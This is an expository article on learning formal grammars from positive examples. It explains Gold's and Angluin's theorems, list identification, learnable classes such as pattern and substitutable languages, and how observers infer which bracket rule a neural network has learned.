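# Learning grammars from positive examples, and finding out which rules a learner has internalised

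## What does it mean to learn a grammar from positive examples?

Learning a grammar from positive examples means working out the rules of a language from strings that belong to it, without seeing any strings marked as wrong. A child who mostly hears well-formed sentences is in roughly this position, and so is a neural network trained on human-written text. Both must generalise from finitely many examples to sentences they have not seen. Computer scientists call the study of such problems grammatical inference.

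The mathematical theory of learning from positive examples goes back to E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper "Language identification in the limit", in which he sought a precise model of what it is to be able to speak a language. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) traces several lines of research to that paper. Gold was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak, but the theorems treat languages only as sets of strings.

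### Strings, languages and grammars

The vocabulary comes from formal language theory, which *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) explains for non-specialists. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as the two brackets `(` and `)`. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, such as `(()`. A language is any set of such strings, whether or not they mean anything. For example, the set containing only `()` and `(())` is a language with two members, and the set of all strings that begin with `(` is a language with infinitely many.

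We can list every string in a finite language. An infinite language needs a grammar, a finite description that picks out exactly its strings, and different grammars can describe the same language. Most languages have no grammar, as Heinz (2010) points out in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*. This is because there are as many sets of strings as real numbers, but only as many finite descriptions as whole numbers. Learning theory deals with the languages that do have grammars, since a learner must end up with something finite.

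A finite automaton is a grammar in the form of a very simple machine. It has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads, and it accepts the string if it finishes in one of certain designated states. For example, three states are enough for the language that consists of the empty string, `()`, `()()`, `()()()` and so on. The machine starts in "ready", which is also its accepting state. An opening bracket moves it from "ready" to "open", and a closing bracket moves it from "open" back to "ready". In either state, the other bracket moves it to "failed", where it stays for the rest of the string.

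A context-free grammar has rules for replacing placeholder symbols, and each rule applies regardless of what stands to the placeholder's left or right. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives a grammar for properly nested brackets. For a single type of bracket, it needs one placeholder, X, and two rules: X may become `(X)X`, or X may be erased. Applying the first rule to X gives `(X)X`, applying it again to the X inside the brackets gives `((X)X)X`, and erasing every remaining X leaves `(())`.

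No finite automaton can check bracket nesting of unlimited depth, because it would have to track how many brackets are still open, and that number has no upper limit. A machine with 100 states that reads 100 opening brackets passes through 101 depths, from 0 to 100, so it must be in the same state at two different depths. It then treats the two alike, although they need different numbers of closing brackets.

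The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages into four levels by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Each level includes every language in the level before it and adds others. The first level contains the regular languages, which a finite automaton can recognise. The second contains the context-free languages, which can be recognised by a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack (a memory that returns only the most recently added item). The third contains the context-sensitive languages, whose machines have a working tape limited by the length of the input. The fourth contains every language that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a general computer, can recognise. According to Fitch and Friederici, most researchers now place human languages slightly above the context-free level.

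### Two rules for brackets

Two bracket languages from a neural network experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) give a small example of why inference is hard. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string. A string of length n satisfies the equal-count rule if o(n) = c(n). It satisfies the nested rule if, in addition, o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so that each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one.

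Of the 16 bracket strings of length 4, six satisfy the equal-count rule and two of those six satisfy the nested rule.

| String | Opening minus closing brackets, after each symbol | Equal-count rule | Nested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no |
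| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | yes | no |

Every nested string is also an equal-count string, because the nested rule is the equal-count rule with a further condition. Adding one rule to the grammar for nested brackets, that X may also become `)X(X`, gives a grammar for the equal-count language. With n pairs of brackets, exactly 1 in n + 1 equal-count strings is nested, so the share falls from a third at length 4 to 1 in 21 at length 40. Yet someone who sees only nested strings, however many, never sees one that conflicts with the equal-count rule.

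### What a learner is, and when it succeeds

Heinz defines a learner as a function from finite sequences of data to grammars. Given one string, it returns a guess at the grammar, and its guess may be different when a second string is added. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers Bayesian procedures and neural networks, so anything proved about all such functions also holds for them.

Learnability is an interesting question only for a class of languages, the set of candidates from which the unknown target comes. For a single language the question is trivial, because a function that ignores its data and always answers "nested" is right whenever the target is the nested language, though nobody would say it had learned anything. The test is whether the same learner gets every language in the class right.

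Gold considered two main ways of presenting the data. A text for a language is an endless sequence of its strings, in any order and with repetitions allowed, that includes every string of the language at least once. An informant is an endless sequence of all the strings over the alphabet, each labelled as in or out of the target language. For the nested language, the string `())(` never appears in a text, but it eventually appears in an informant with the label "out".

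A learner identifies a language in the limit if, after finitely many examples, it settles on a correct grammar and never changes its guess. It identifies a class from text if it does this for every language in the class and on every text for that language. Suppose the class contains just the two bracket languages. A learner can succeed by guessing "nested" until it sees a string in which a closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match, and guessing "equal-count" from then on. If the target is the nested language, the learner never changes its guess, because no such string appears. If the target is the equal-count language, a string like `)(` must eventually appear, because a text includes every string in the language, and the learner then switches to the correct guess.

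Under this definition, the learner need not know that it has finished. In the example, a learner that has seen a million nested strings and still guesses "nested" may be right, or the next string may make it change its guess, and it cannot tell which from its data. As Heinz stresses, a final grammar that is wrong about a single string counts as a failure. However, there is no limit on how many examples the learner may use before it settles. Gold proved that even so, no learner can identify the class of all regular languages from text.

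### The learner's problem and the observer's problem

So far, the problem has been to infer a language from its strings. An observer may also want to know what the learner has learned. If the learner is an algorithm that outputs a grammar, the observer can read it. But a neural network's rule, if it has one, is implicit in thousands or billions of numerical weights, so the observer has to infer it from how the network behaves or from what happens inside it.

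The bracket experiment is an example of this second problem. Li and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label bracket strings as true or false, and chose training strings that each satisfied both rules or neither. The negative examples therefore all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and none were like `())(`. Either rule labels all of this data correctly. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same set-up and describes how the networks differ on strings excluded from the training data, such as `))((`. A network that follows the nested rule labels these strings "false", while one that follows the equal-count rule labels them "true".

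An observer has some advantages that the learner lacked. A learner from text must take the strings as they come, but the observer can choose which strings to present and see whether the network accepts each one. The observer can also look at the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. But the observer can run only finitely many tests, and the network may follow neither of the rules the observer had in mind. Even knowing the network's language would not settle which procedure it uses, because two networks might accept exactly the same strings by different procedures.

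### What counts as the language of a neural network

If a network labels strings true or false, its language is simply the set of strings it labels true. A language model instead takes the beginning of a string and assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including a special symbol that marks the end of the string. Training raises the probability of the strings in a large collection of examples. This is close to learning from text in Gold's sense, though a real collection is finite, may contain mistakes, and repeats common strings far more often than rare ones.

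A language model learns a probability distribution over strings, which does not divide them into members and non-members of a language. Counting every string with a probability above zero as a member does not help, because language models usually compute the probability of each symbol with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. The probability of a whole string is the product of its symbols' probabilities, so every string, however garbled, has a probability above zero. All such models would therefore have the same language, the set of all strings.

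Setting a minimum probability for the whole string works no better. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 strings can have a probability of 0.001 or above. Any fixed minimum therefore leaves a finite language, and it may exclude long correct strings while keeping short incorrect ones.

Hewitt and colleagues apply the cut-off at each step instead. They pick a number ε greater than zero and keep the strings in which every symbol, including the end symbol, has probability at least ε given the symbols before it. They call this set the model's locally ε-truncated support. By their definition, a model generates a language if, for some ε, this set is exactly that language.

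Suppose a model has produced `()` and assigns a probability of 0.55 to an opening bracket next, 0.42 to the end of the string and 0.03 to a closing bracket. If the cut-off ε is 0.05, the closing bracket falls below it, so no string that begins with `())` is in the truncated support, and the model conforms to the nested rule at this step. If ε is 0.02, the closing bracket passes, and `())(` is in the truncated support provided that its last bracket and the end symbol also reach 0.02. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one model generates many languages as ε varies, and that a softmax model generates the set of all strings when ε is small enough. A claim that a language model "has" the nested language is therefore incomplete without the cut-off.

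The nested language's place in the Chomsky hierarchy further limits such claims. Hewitt and colleagues study recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry forward a fixed-size memory of d numbers with p bits each. This memory has at most 2^(dp) states, so the network is a very large finite automaton. It therefore cannot track unlimited nesting, and the paper's positive results concern brackets nested up to a fixed depth.

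*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) objects to using a cut-off at all, arguing that it discards the probabilities, which are the whole point of a language model. A symbol with probability 0.051 might pass while one with 0.049 fails, and the resulting set of strings would hide how close they were. The paper proposes studying the distribution directly instead. The objection is strongest when many probabilities lie near the threshold. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) observes that this does not happen in the constructions by Hewitt and colleagues, where one constant bounds the probabilities of valid continuations from below and another bounds those of invalid continuations from above. If the gap between the two constants is wide, the exact choice of ε hardly matters. In the numerical example, every cut-off above 0.03 and up to 0.42 allows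 the same symbols after `()`. For a trained model, though, the gap would have to hold after every possible beginning of a string, and an observer can check only some of them.

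## Why can positive examples fail to single out the right language?

The learner that identifies the two bracket languages succeeds because it guesses "nested" first. If it started with "equal-count" and the target were the nested language, no example would ever make it change its guess. It would have overgeneralised, which means guessing a language that contains the target and also strings outside it. A guess that is too small can be corrected, because the text eventually includes a string that the guess leaves out.

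This suggests guessing the smallest language that fits the examples, and moving to a larger one only when a new string requires it. That strategy works for the two bracket languages. It can fail when there are infinitely many candidates, and Gold proved in 1967 that for some classes of languages every strategy fails.

### Gold's theorem

The theorem is that no learner can identify from text any class that contains every finite language over some alphabet and at least one infinite language.

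An alphabet with a single letter is enough to see why. Let L₁ be the language {`a`}, L₂ the language {`a`, `aa`}, L₃ the language {`a`, `aa`, `aaa`}, and so on. Let A be the infinite language of all strings of one or more a's. The proof in Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, imagines an adversary who knows how the learner works and chooses the examples accordingly. For these languages, the adversary proceeds in stages:

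1. Present `a` again and again. An endless run of `a` is a text for L₁, so a learner that can identify L₁ must at some point guess L₁.
2. When it does, switch to `aa` and repeat that. The whole sequence, if it went on like this for ever, would be a text for L₂, so the learner must at some point guess L₂.
3. When it does, switch to `aaa`, and continue in the same way through all the lengths.

If at some stage n the learner never guesses Lₙ, the adversary stays at that stage forever. The sequence is then a text for Lₙ, and the learner fails on Lₙ. If the learner instead makes the expected guess at every stage, the sequence includes every string of a's and is therefore a text for A. The learner fails on A because it changes its guess infinitely often. The adversary is only a way of describing the sequence, and a text of this kind exists for every learner.

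A cautious learner, which always guesses the smallest language that fits, identifies every Lₙ. But if the target is A, it keeps seeing longer strings and never stops changing its guess. A bold learner might do the same until it has seen 1,000 different strings, then guess A from then on. It identifies A, but if the target is L₁₀₀₀, it will eventually see 1,000 different strings, guess A, and never see a string that contradicts that guess. With a higher threshold, it would still fail on larger finite languages.

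A compromise can also fail. Suppose the learner guesses A as long as new longest strings keep appearing, and falls back to the smallest language that fits whenever the last 1,000 examples have included none. This learner identifies every Lₙ, and it settles on A if the text introduces longer strings quickly enough. But if a text for A repeats each string 2,000 times before moving on to the next, the learner switches back and forth forever. The learner treats the absence of longer strings as evidence, and Johnson stresses that the theorem covers such learners too.

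The same argument works for any other infinite language if Lₙ is the set of its first n strings in some fixed order. It also applies however much memory or computing power the learner has, since the learner can be any function from examples to guesses.

### Regular and context-free languages

A learner that identifies a class also identifies every smaller class inside it. Adding candidates to an unidentifiable class therefore cannot make it identifiable.

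Every finite language is regular. A finite automaton can recognise it with one state for each possible beginning of a string in the language, and one more for failure. The language A is also regular, because an automaton only has to check that it has read at least one `a`. The class of regular languages therefore contains every finite language and an infinite one, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify this class from text. The same is true of the context-free and context-sensitive languages, since both classes include all the regular ones.

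The difficulty comes from the way the candidate languages are nested inside one another. Johnson found several works of cognitive science that instead conclude, in one version or another, that these languages are too complicated to learn from examples. Johnson rejects this reading because the proof places no condition on how complex any individual language is. The languages in the proof are about as simple as languages get. A class of infinitely many very intricate languages, by contrast, is easy to identify if no two of them share a string, because the first example belongs to only one of them.

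Johnson's version of the theorem applies to any class that contains an endless chain of languages, each a proper part of the next, together with the language that combines them all. The languages in the chain need not be finite. For example, one such class contains the languages of bracket strings properly nested to a depth of at most 1, at most 2, at most 3 and so on, together with the nested language, in which depth has no limit. Each depth-limited language is infinite, and together they make up the nested language. No learner can identify this class from text. Roughly speaking, a learner cannot find out from correct strings alone whether there is a limit on depth.

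### Angluin's tell-tale sets

Gold's theorem identifies some classes that no learner can learn from positive examples, but not all of them. In 1980 Dana Angluin used tell-tale sets to work out exactly which classes are unlearnable. A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite set of strings from L such that no other candidate language inside L contains them all. Once a learner has seen all of these strings, guessing L cannot be an overgeneralisation. When the two bracket languages are the only candidates, the string `)(` alone is a tell-tale set for the equal-count language.

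Angluin's theorem concerns classes whose languages we can list as C₁, C₂, C₃, … so that one program decides, for any i and any string, whether the string belongs to Cᵢ. The regular languages and the context-free languages are both such classes. A computable learner can identify such a class from text if and only if one program can list, for each i, the strings of a tell-tale set for Cᵢ. The program need not signal when the list is complete.

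Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, proves both directions. Suppose first that the program exists. After n examples, the learner guesses the first candidate from C₁ to Cₙ that passes two tests. The candidate must contain every example so far, and the examples must include every tell-tale string that the program has listed for it within n steps.

To see that this works, let Cⱼ be the first entry in the list that equals the target. It passes both tests from some point on, because its tell-tale set is finite and the text eventually includes all of it. Each of the finitely many earlier candidates eventually fails a test and keeps failing it. If the candidate lacks some string of the target, that string eventually appears and the candidate fails the first test. If the candidate contains the whole target, the target is a smaller candidate inside it, and so lacks at least one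 of the larger candidate's tell-tale strings. That string never appears in the text, so the larger candidate fails the second test once the program has listed the string.

Now suppose instead that some learner identifies the class, and let L be any language in it. There must be a finite sequence of strings from L after which no further strings from L would change the learner's guess. If there were none, an adversary could always find more strings from L that change the guess. The adversary could also add the next unused string of L each time, producing a text for L on which the learner never settles. Shafer calls such a sequence a locking sequence, and the learner's guess after it must be L.

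The strings in the locking sequence form a tell-tale set. If a smaller candidate inside L contained them all, a text for that candidate could begin with the locking sequence, and the learner would keep guessing L for ever. To list these strings, a program can feed the learner strings from L and search for continuations that change its guess, printing each one it finds. It will find only finitely many, but there is no general way to tell which is the last, so the theorem cannot require the program to signal that it has finished.

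The requirement that a program list the tell-tale sets matters only for computable learners. If the learner can be any function, computable or not, it is enough that each language has a tell-tale set. Results in the survey by Lange and colleagues imply that in some classes every language has a tell-tale set but no program lists them. In such classes, a computable learner can still eventually produce only correct grammars for the target, but for some targets it may keep switching between different grammars for the same language.

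### Two classes compared

In the class containing A and the finite languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each finite language is its own tell-tale set. A has no tell-tale set because, for any finite set of strings of a's whose longest member has n letters, Lₙ contains the whole set and is a proper subset of A. The class is therefore unidentifiable by Angluin's theorem, as Gold's proof had already shown.

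In the class of tails, the n-th language contains the string of n a's and all longer strings of a's, {a^n, a^(n+1), ...}. These languages are also nested without end, and each is infinite. But every smaller tail inside the n-th one starts later and so lacks a^n, which makes {a^n} a tell-tale set. A learner can succeed by always guessing the tail that starts at the shortest string seen so far. If that string has 50 letters, the guess can change at most 49 more times.

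The tail that starts at `a` is the language A, so the same language has a one-string tell-tale set in the class of tails and none in Gold's class. The difference comes from the other languages in each class. In the class of tails, only finitely many candidates are larger than any given one, so a learner that starts small and moves up must eventually stop. In Gold's class, when the target is A, such a learner keeps moving to larger languages and never reaches A.

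### When overgeneralising is unavoidable

The learner in Angluin's theorem may overgeneralise for a time, because it can guess a large language before the program has listed the tell-tale string that would rule it out. A stricter learner changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. It must never overgeneralise, because no positive example would contradict a guess that is too large. Lange and colleagues show that such learners exist if a program can list each tell-tale set and then stop. They also describe a class that an ordinary learner can identify but a strict one cannot.

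The class relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it ever stops (the halting problem). For each number k, the class contains the infinite language of strings with k a's followed by any number of b's. If the k-th program stops after s steps when given k as input, the class also contains, for each n from 1 to s, the finite subset of this language whose strings have at most n b's.

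An ordinary learner can guess the infinite language while it runs the k-th program. If the program stops, the learner switches to the smallest candidate that fits, even though no example has contradicted its guess. A strict learner would have to rule out every finite piece as the target before it guessed the infinite language. If it managed this for every k, we could use it to solve the halting problem. Any successful learner for this class must therefore sometimes overgeneralise, and must be able to recover for reasons that do not come from the examples.

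### What the theorems leave open

A learner that always guesses the same language learns that language, so neither theorem makes any particular language unlearnable. Anyone who claims that a language is unlearnable "according to Gold" has to specify the class of candidate languages, and the claim is then about that class.

Gold requires the learner's final grammar to be exactly correct, which is strict, since a child whose grammar was wrong about one string in a billion would pass for a native speaker. *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (2021) relaxes this requirement by defining a distance between languages. A learner succeeds if the distance between its guess and the target tends to zero as it sees more examples.

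Much then depends on the choice of distance. Suppose that a string of n a's has weight 1/2^n, and that the distance between two languages is the total weight of the strings on which they disagree. The distance from L₁₀ to A is then 1/1,024, and the cautious learner gets arbitrarily close to A without ever settling on it. But a learner that always guesses the set of examples seen so far also gets arbitrarily close to the target, whatever the target is, so a learner can succeed without generalising at all. A useful relaxation would have to penalise mistakes on long and rare strings more heavily.

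Gold's definition is also strict about the order of presentation, because a learner fails if even one text defeats it, however strange that text is. The sequences in the proof repeat strings just long enough to mislead the particular learner, which ordinary speech does not do. Johnson compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but causes no trouble for actual calculators. This is his main reason for doubting arguments from Gold's theorem to innate grammar.

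The definition is far more lenient than everyday standards in one respect, though, since it sets no deadline. Johnson points out that with a fixed deadline of n examples, even a class of two languages is unidentifiable if they share a string. The first n examples can all be strings that belong to both. For the two bracket languages, a text that begins with a million copies of `()` would prevent identification by any deadline of up to a million examples.

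### Learners that may give several guesses

Another way to relax the definition is to let the learner output a list of up to k guesses after each example, as Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) do in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every list contains the target language.

Allowing the learner two guesses at a time is enough to overcome Gold's original obstacle. For the class of all finite languages plus one infinite language, the learner can always guess both the infinite language and the set of strings seen so far. One of these guesses is correct from the start if the target is infinite, and once every string in the target has appeared if it is finite.

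Charikar and colleagues use an example in which the strings are whole numbers, positive and negative. The candidates are the set of all whole numbers and every set that lacks exactly one of them. A single guess fails because the full set has no tell-tale set. Any finite collection of numbers that has appeared also fits a candidate that lacks a number not yet seen. With two guesses, the learner always lists the full set as one of them. Its other guess is the set that lacks the first number not yet seen in a fixed order, such as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2. If 7 is missing, every number before 7 in that order eventually appears and 7 never does, so this guess settles on the right set.

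If the class also includes every set that lacks exactly two numbers, two guesses are no longer enough. An adversary can keep three candidates possible: the full set, the set without some number i, and the set without i and j. A list of two must omit at least one of them. Whenever the list omits the full set or the set without i, the adversary goes back to presenting the omitted language, starting with its smallest number not yet presented. The resulting sequence is a text for a language that the learner leaves off its list infinitely often. Three guesses are enough for this class. In general, when up to k numbers may be missing, the learner needs k + 1 guesses, and when any finite number may be missing, no list of fixed length is enough.

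That last case also applies to regular languages, because the whole numbers can be replaced by the strings `a`, `aa`, `aaa` and so on, and any language that contains all but finitely many of these strings is regular. So a learner cannot learn the class of all regular languages, even if it is allowed a list of guesses of any fixed length instead of a single guess.

The exact condition for success with k guesses extends Angluin's recursively. For k = 1, every language in the class must have an ordinary tell-tale set. For larger k, the requirement is weaker. Every language must have a finite set of strings such that any smaller candidate that lies inside the language and contains all those strings meets the condition for k − 1. In the class of sets missing at most one number, the full set meets the condition for two guesses because each smaller candidate lacks exactly one number and has no other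 candidate inside it.

Charikar and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to a simpler one. A class is identifiable with k guesses exactly when we can divide it into k classes that are each identifiable with one guess. For example, the class of finite languages is identifiable with one guess, and so is the class containing only A, but their union is not.

In ordinary classification, where the task is to predict labels and the data include both kinds of label, a list adds no power, because a learner with k hypotheses can test them on fresh data and keep the best. A learner given a text has no such test. Suppose its list contains the full set of numbers and the set without 7. The second guess guarantees that the right answer is on the list, but every further example other than 7 fits both sets, so the learner cannot tell whether 7 is still to come.

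Charikar and colleagues also consider examples drawn independently from a distribution that gives a nonzero probability to every string in the target language and to no other string. If a class is identifiable with k guesses, a suitable learner's probability of leaving the target off its list falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the class is not identifiable with k guesses, every learner has some target and distribution for which that probability does not tend to zero. Random sampling therefore does not remove the difficulty when any such distribution is allowed.

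## Which languages can be identified from positive examples alone?

No learner can identify all the regular languages from text, but one may still identify a smaller class. If the class contains an infinite language, it must leave out some of the finite ones, and every language in the class needs a tell-tale set. Several large classes meet these conditions, and each has an algorithm that relies on a property its languages share.

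### Finite thickness and pattern languages

A class has finite thickness if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. The class of tails has this property, since a string of 50 a's belongs to just 50 tails. Gold's class does not, because `a` belongs to every language in it.

Angluin proved in 1980 that a learner can identify any class with finite thickness, provided that one program can decide membership for all its languages. Lange and colleagues describe a simple method. The learner works through a list of the candidate languages, C₁, C₂, C₃, …, without repetition. After n examples, it finds the languages among C₁ to Cₙ that contain every example so far, and guesses the set of strings they all share. Because the class has finite thickness, only finitely many candidates contain the first example, so the learner eventually considers all of them. A candidate that lacks some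 string of the target is ruled out when that string appears. The remaining candidates are the target and any languages that contain it, so the strings they all share are exactly those in the target.

Finite thickness is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, since the class of all finite languages lacks it but is identifiable. If a class has finite thickness, the class of all unions of up to k of its languages is also identifiable, for any fixed k. Without a limit on k, the class of unions may not be identifiable. For example, the class that contains the set of all strings and every language with a single member has finite thickness, because each string belongs to just two of its languages. But the finite unions of these languages include every finite language and an infinite one, so by Gold's theorem the class of these unions is not identifiable.

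The pattern languages, which Angluin also introduced, are the classic example of finite thickness. A pattern is a string of letters and variables. Its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever that variable occurs. Over the alphabet of `a` and `b`, the pattern `xx` yields `aa`, `bb`, `abab` and every other string with two identical halves. A replacement never shortens the pattern, so a string of length n can match only patterns of length n or less. There are finitely many of these if patterns that differ only in their variable names count as the same pattern.

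A learner can take the longest patterns that match all the examples and guess one whose language is as small as possible. Given `aa`, it guesses the pattern `aa`, which has no variables. If `bb` comes next, the two-symbol patterns that match both examples are `xx` and `xy`. The learner guesses `xx`, because every string that matches `xx` also matches `xy`. If the target is `xy`, the language of all strings with at least two letters, then a string like `ab` eventually appears and the learner changes its guess to `xy`.

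So two examples are enough to identify the language of `xx`, which is not even context-free. The language whose only members are `ab` and `ba`, however, is not a pattern language. From those two strings the learner wrongly guesses `xy`, and no further example will contradict that guess.

Even a small change to the definition can remove finite thickness. If variables can also be replaced with the empty string, the string `a` matches the patterns `axx`, `axxx`, `axxxx` and so on. Lange and colleagues recount that whether the resulting class could be learned was an open question for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that, for several alphabet sizes, no learner can identify it.

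### Strictly local languages

We can define the simplest kind of strictly local language by listing which symbols may begin a string, which may end it, and which may directly follow which. The learner collects the first symbols, last symbols and neighbouring pairs in its examples, and guesses the language of all strings that use only these.

Suppose the examples are `ab` and `abab`. Both begin with `a` and end with `b`, and the only neighbouring pairs are `ab` and `ba`. The strings that fit this description are `ab`, `abab`, `ababab` and so on. This language is usually written (ab)+, where the plus sign means "one or more copies".

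If the target is strictly local, this guess is never too large, because the target must permit every pair that occurs in its own strings. With two letters, the guess can grow at most eight times, because there are two possible first symbols, two possible last symbols and four possible pairs. Once everything the target permits has appeared, the guess is correct.

A finite set of strings from the target is a characteristic sample for a learner if the learner guesses correctly whenever its examples include that set. For (ab)+ and the pair-collecting learner, the single string `abab` is a characteristic sample. Lange and colleagues also define a version that does not depend on the learner. It is a finite subset of the target, and every candidate that contains it must contain the whole target. This requirement is stronger than that for a tell-tale set. In the class of languages that each lack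 exactly one string of a's, no language contains another, so each trivially has a tell-tale set. But any finite set of examples from one of these languages also fits infinitely many others, so none of them has a characteristic sample of this stronger kind.

If the pair-collecting learner sees `ab` and `aabb`, it collects the pairs `aa`, `ab` and `bb` and guesses a+b+, the language of one or more a's followed by one or more b's. That is correct if the source is a+b+. If the source is a^n b^n, where the number of a's must equal the number of b's, the guess wrongly includes `aab` and infinitely many other strings. No positive example will contradict the guess, because every string in a^n b^n is also in a+b+.

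A wider window does not solve the problem. A learner that collects sequences of ten symbols instead of pairs can exclude `aab`, but after enough examples of a^n b^n it still accepts 20 a's followed by 30 b's. The width also has to be fixed in advance. Every finite language is strictly local for a window wider than its longest string, so the class of strictly local languages of all widths contains every finite language and some infinite ones. By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify such a class from positive examples.

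### Reversible languages

Angluin introduced the reversible languages in 1982. A regular language is reversible if, whenever two beginnings share one ending, they share all their endings. The learner starts with an automaton that has a separate state for every beginning in the sample, then merges states wherever this rule requires it.

For example, if the learner is given the nested strings `()`, `()()` and `(())`, it merges the states for the beginnings `(` and `(()`, because adding `)` to either completes one of the strings. It also merges the states for the empty beginning and `()`, because adding `()` to either completes one. When no more merging is necessary, three states remain, which correspond to zero, one and two open brackets. The learner has generalised from three examples to the infinite language of strings properly nested to a depth of at most 2, including the empty string.

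This guess is the smallest reversible language that contains the examples, so if the target is reversible, the guess contains no strings outside it. The full nested language is not regular, and a learner given a text for it would keep adding states for deeper strings and never settle. Angluin also defined k-reversible languages, a class that grows with k, in which two beginnings are interchangeable only if their last k symbols also agree.

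### Substitutable languages

The same idea works for context-free languages if the learner compares pieces from anywhere in a string, not just the beginning. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed finding a language's categories by looking for expressions that can replace one another. Clark and Eyraud (2007), in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*, turned this proposal into an algorithm with a proof.

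The context of a piece is what stands to its left and right in a string of the language. In `acb`, the context of `c` is `a` on the left and `b` on the right. A sample can show that two pieces share one context, but a grammar needs to know whether they share all of them. Clark and Eyraud define a language as substitutable if the one always implies the other, so that any two non-empty pieces with one context in common are interchangeable everywhere. Their learner works as follows:

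1. List every non-empty piece of every example.
2. Put two pieces in the same group if they share a context in the examples, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.
3. Give each group a placeholder. Whenever a listed piece consists of two shorter pieces, add a rule that its placeholder may become the placeholders of those two pieces. The placeholder for a single letter may become that letter.
4. Start from the group that contains the whole examples.

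Suppose the examples are `acb` and `aacbb`. In the first string `c` occurs between `a` and `b`, and in the second `acb` does, so `c` and `acb` belong to the same group, with placeholder X. Splitting `acb` into its letters then gives the rules that X may become `aXb` or `c`. The algorithm adds other rules, but they are redundant. The grammar generates `c`, `acb`, `aacbb`, `aaacbbb` and so on, which is a^n c b^n. It generates `c` by itself, although the learner never saw that string, because `c` is interchangeable with the complete string `acb`.

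If the target is substitutable, every swap turns one correct string into another, so the guess never contains an incorrect string. Clark and Eyraud also prove that every substitutable context-free language has a characteristic sample with at most one string for each rule of a grammar for it. For a^n c b^n, the strings `c` and `acb` are enough. The learner's running time is polynomial in the total length of the examples. But the examples may have to be very long, because a grammar with n rules that keep doubling a string can generate a single string of 2^n letters.

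The language a^n b^n is not substitutable. In `ab` and `aabb`, `a` and `aab` both occur at the start of the string, followed only by `b`. In a substitutable language they would therefore be interchangeable, but replacing the first `a` of `aabb` with `aab` gives `aababb`, which is not in the language. The marker `c` prevents such swaps in a^n c b^n, because a piece that contains the marker never shares a context with one that does not.

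The nested language is not substitutable either. Suppose the learner again sees `()`, `()()` and `(())`. In `(())` the piece `()` stands between an opening and a closing bracket, and in `()()` the piece `)(` does, so the learner concludes that `()` and `)(` are interchangeable. It can then replace the second half of `()()` to obtain `())(`, which is not nested. Working through the remaining groups shows that its grammar generates every non-empty string with equally many opening and closing brackets. This equal-count language is substitutable, so the learner generalises no further. It has identified the target if that is the equal-count language, even though all three examples are nested. If the target is the nested language, the learner has overgeneralised, and no further positive example can contradict its guess.

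Some languages with nesting can still be identified from positive examples. Clark and Eyraud compare their class with the "very simple" languages, for which Takashi Yokomori published a learner in 2003. Every rule of a very simple grammar produces a letter followed by zero or more placeholders, and no letter appears in more than one rule. One such grammar has a single placeholder, S, which may become `(SS` or `)`. It generates exactly the correctly nested bracket strings with one extra closing bracket at the end, so Yokomori's learner can identify that language from text.

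### How far the approach now reaches

Later work has mostly looked for more cautious conditions on swapping. *Identification in the Limit of k, l-Substitutable Context-Free Languages* (Yoshinaka, 2008) also requires the k symbols before the two pieces and the l symbols after them to match. Setting k and l to 1 is enough to handle a^n b^n, because a piece with an `a` before it and a `b` after it spans the point where the a's change to b's, so swapping it for another such piece cannot create a second change. *Identification of Substitutable Context-Free Languages over Infinite Alphabets from Positive Data* (Numaya, Hendrian and colleagues, 2023) extended the original method to infinite alphabets.

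The most general result here is for multiple context-free languages. In their grammars, one placeholder can produce several pieces that end up in different parts of the string. These languages include a^n b^n c^n and a^n b^m c^n d^m, neither of which is context-free. *The Value of Finite Observation in Positive-Data Learning of Multiple Context-Free Languages* (Kuriyama, 2026) gives the learner a finite automaton in addition to the examples. The learner treats pieces as interchangeable only if they share a context and have the same effect on the automaton from every state.

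For a^n b^n, a suitable automaton recognises a+b+, checking the order of the letters but not their numbers. The pieces `a` and `aab` affect it differently, because another `a` may follow the first but not the second, so the learner can tell them apart. The learner infers from the examples that the numbers must be equal. Kuriyama proves that this works for any multiple context-free language that combines a known regular pattern with equations between the numbers of letters, which includes both of the languages above. MIX, the language of strings with equally many a's, b's and c's in any order, does not need an automaton.

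Identification depends on how much the learner knows in advance. Kuriyama shows that a learner given only an upper limit on the size of the helpful information can still succeed by combining all the possibilities within that limit, although the combined information grows exponentially with the limit. Without a limit, identification is impossible, because every regular language meets the condition with the help of its own automaton. The class would then contain all the regular languages, which cannot be identified from positive examples alone.

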